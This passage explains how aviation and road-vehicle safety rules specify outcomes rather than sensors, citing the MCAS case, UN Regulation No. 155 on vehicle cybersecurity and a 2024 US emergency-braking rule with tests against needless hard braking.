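Regulators have mostly specified results and left the choice of sensors to manufacturers. Airliner certification rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so in practice designers must duplicate anything critical. The original MCAS shows that the rule protects people only if the manufacturer recognises how dangerous a failure would be.

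For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to assess the risk of cyberattacks and test whether their protections work. It lists false satellite navigation messages among the threats but does not require a car to have more than one type of sensor. A 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking also leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer, and sets speeds at which a car must avoid a collision. It includes tests in which the car must not brake hard, such as driving over a steel plate in the road, so a manufacturer cannot pass just by making the system more sensitive.
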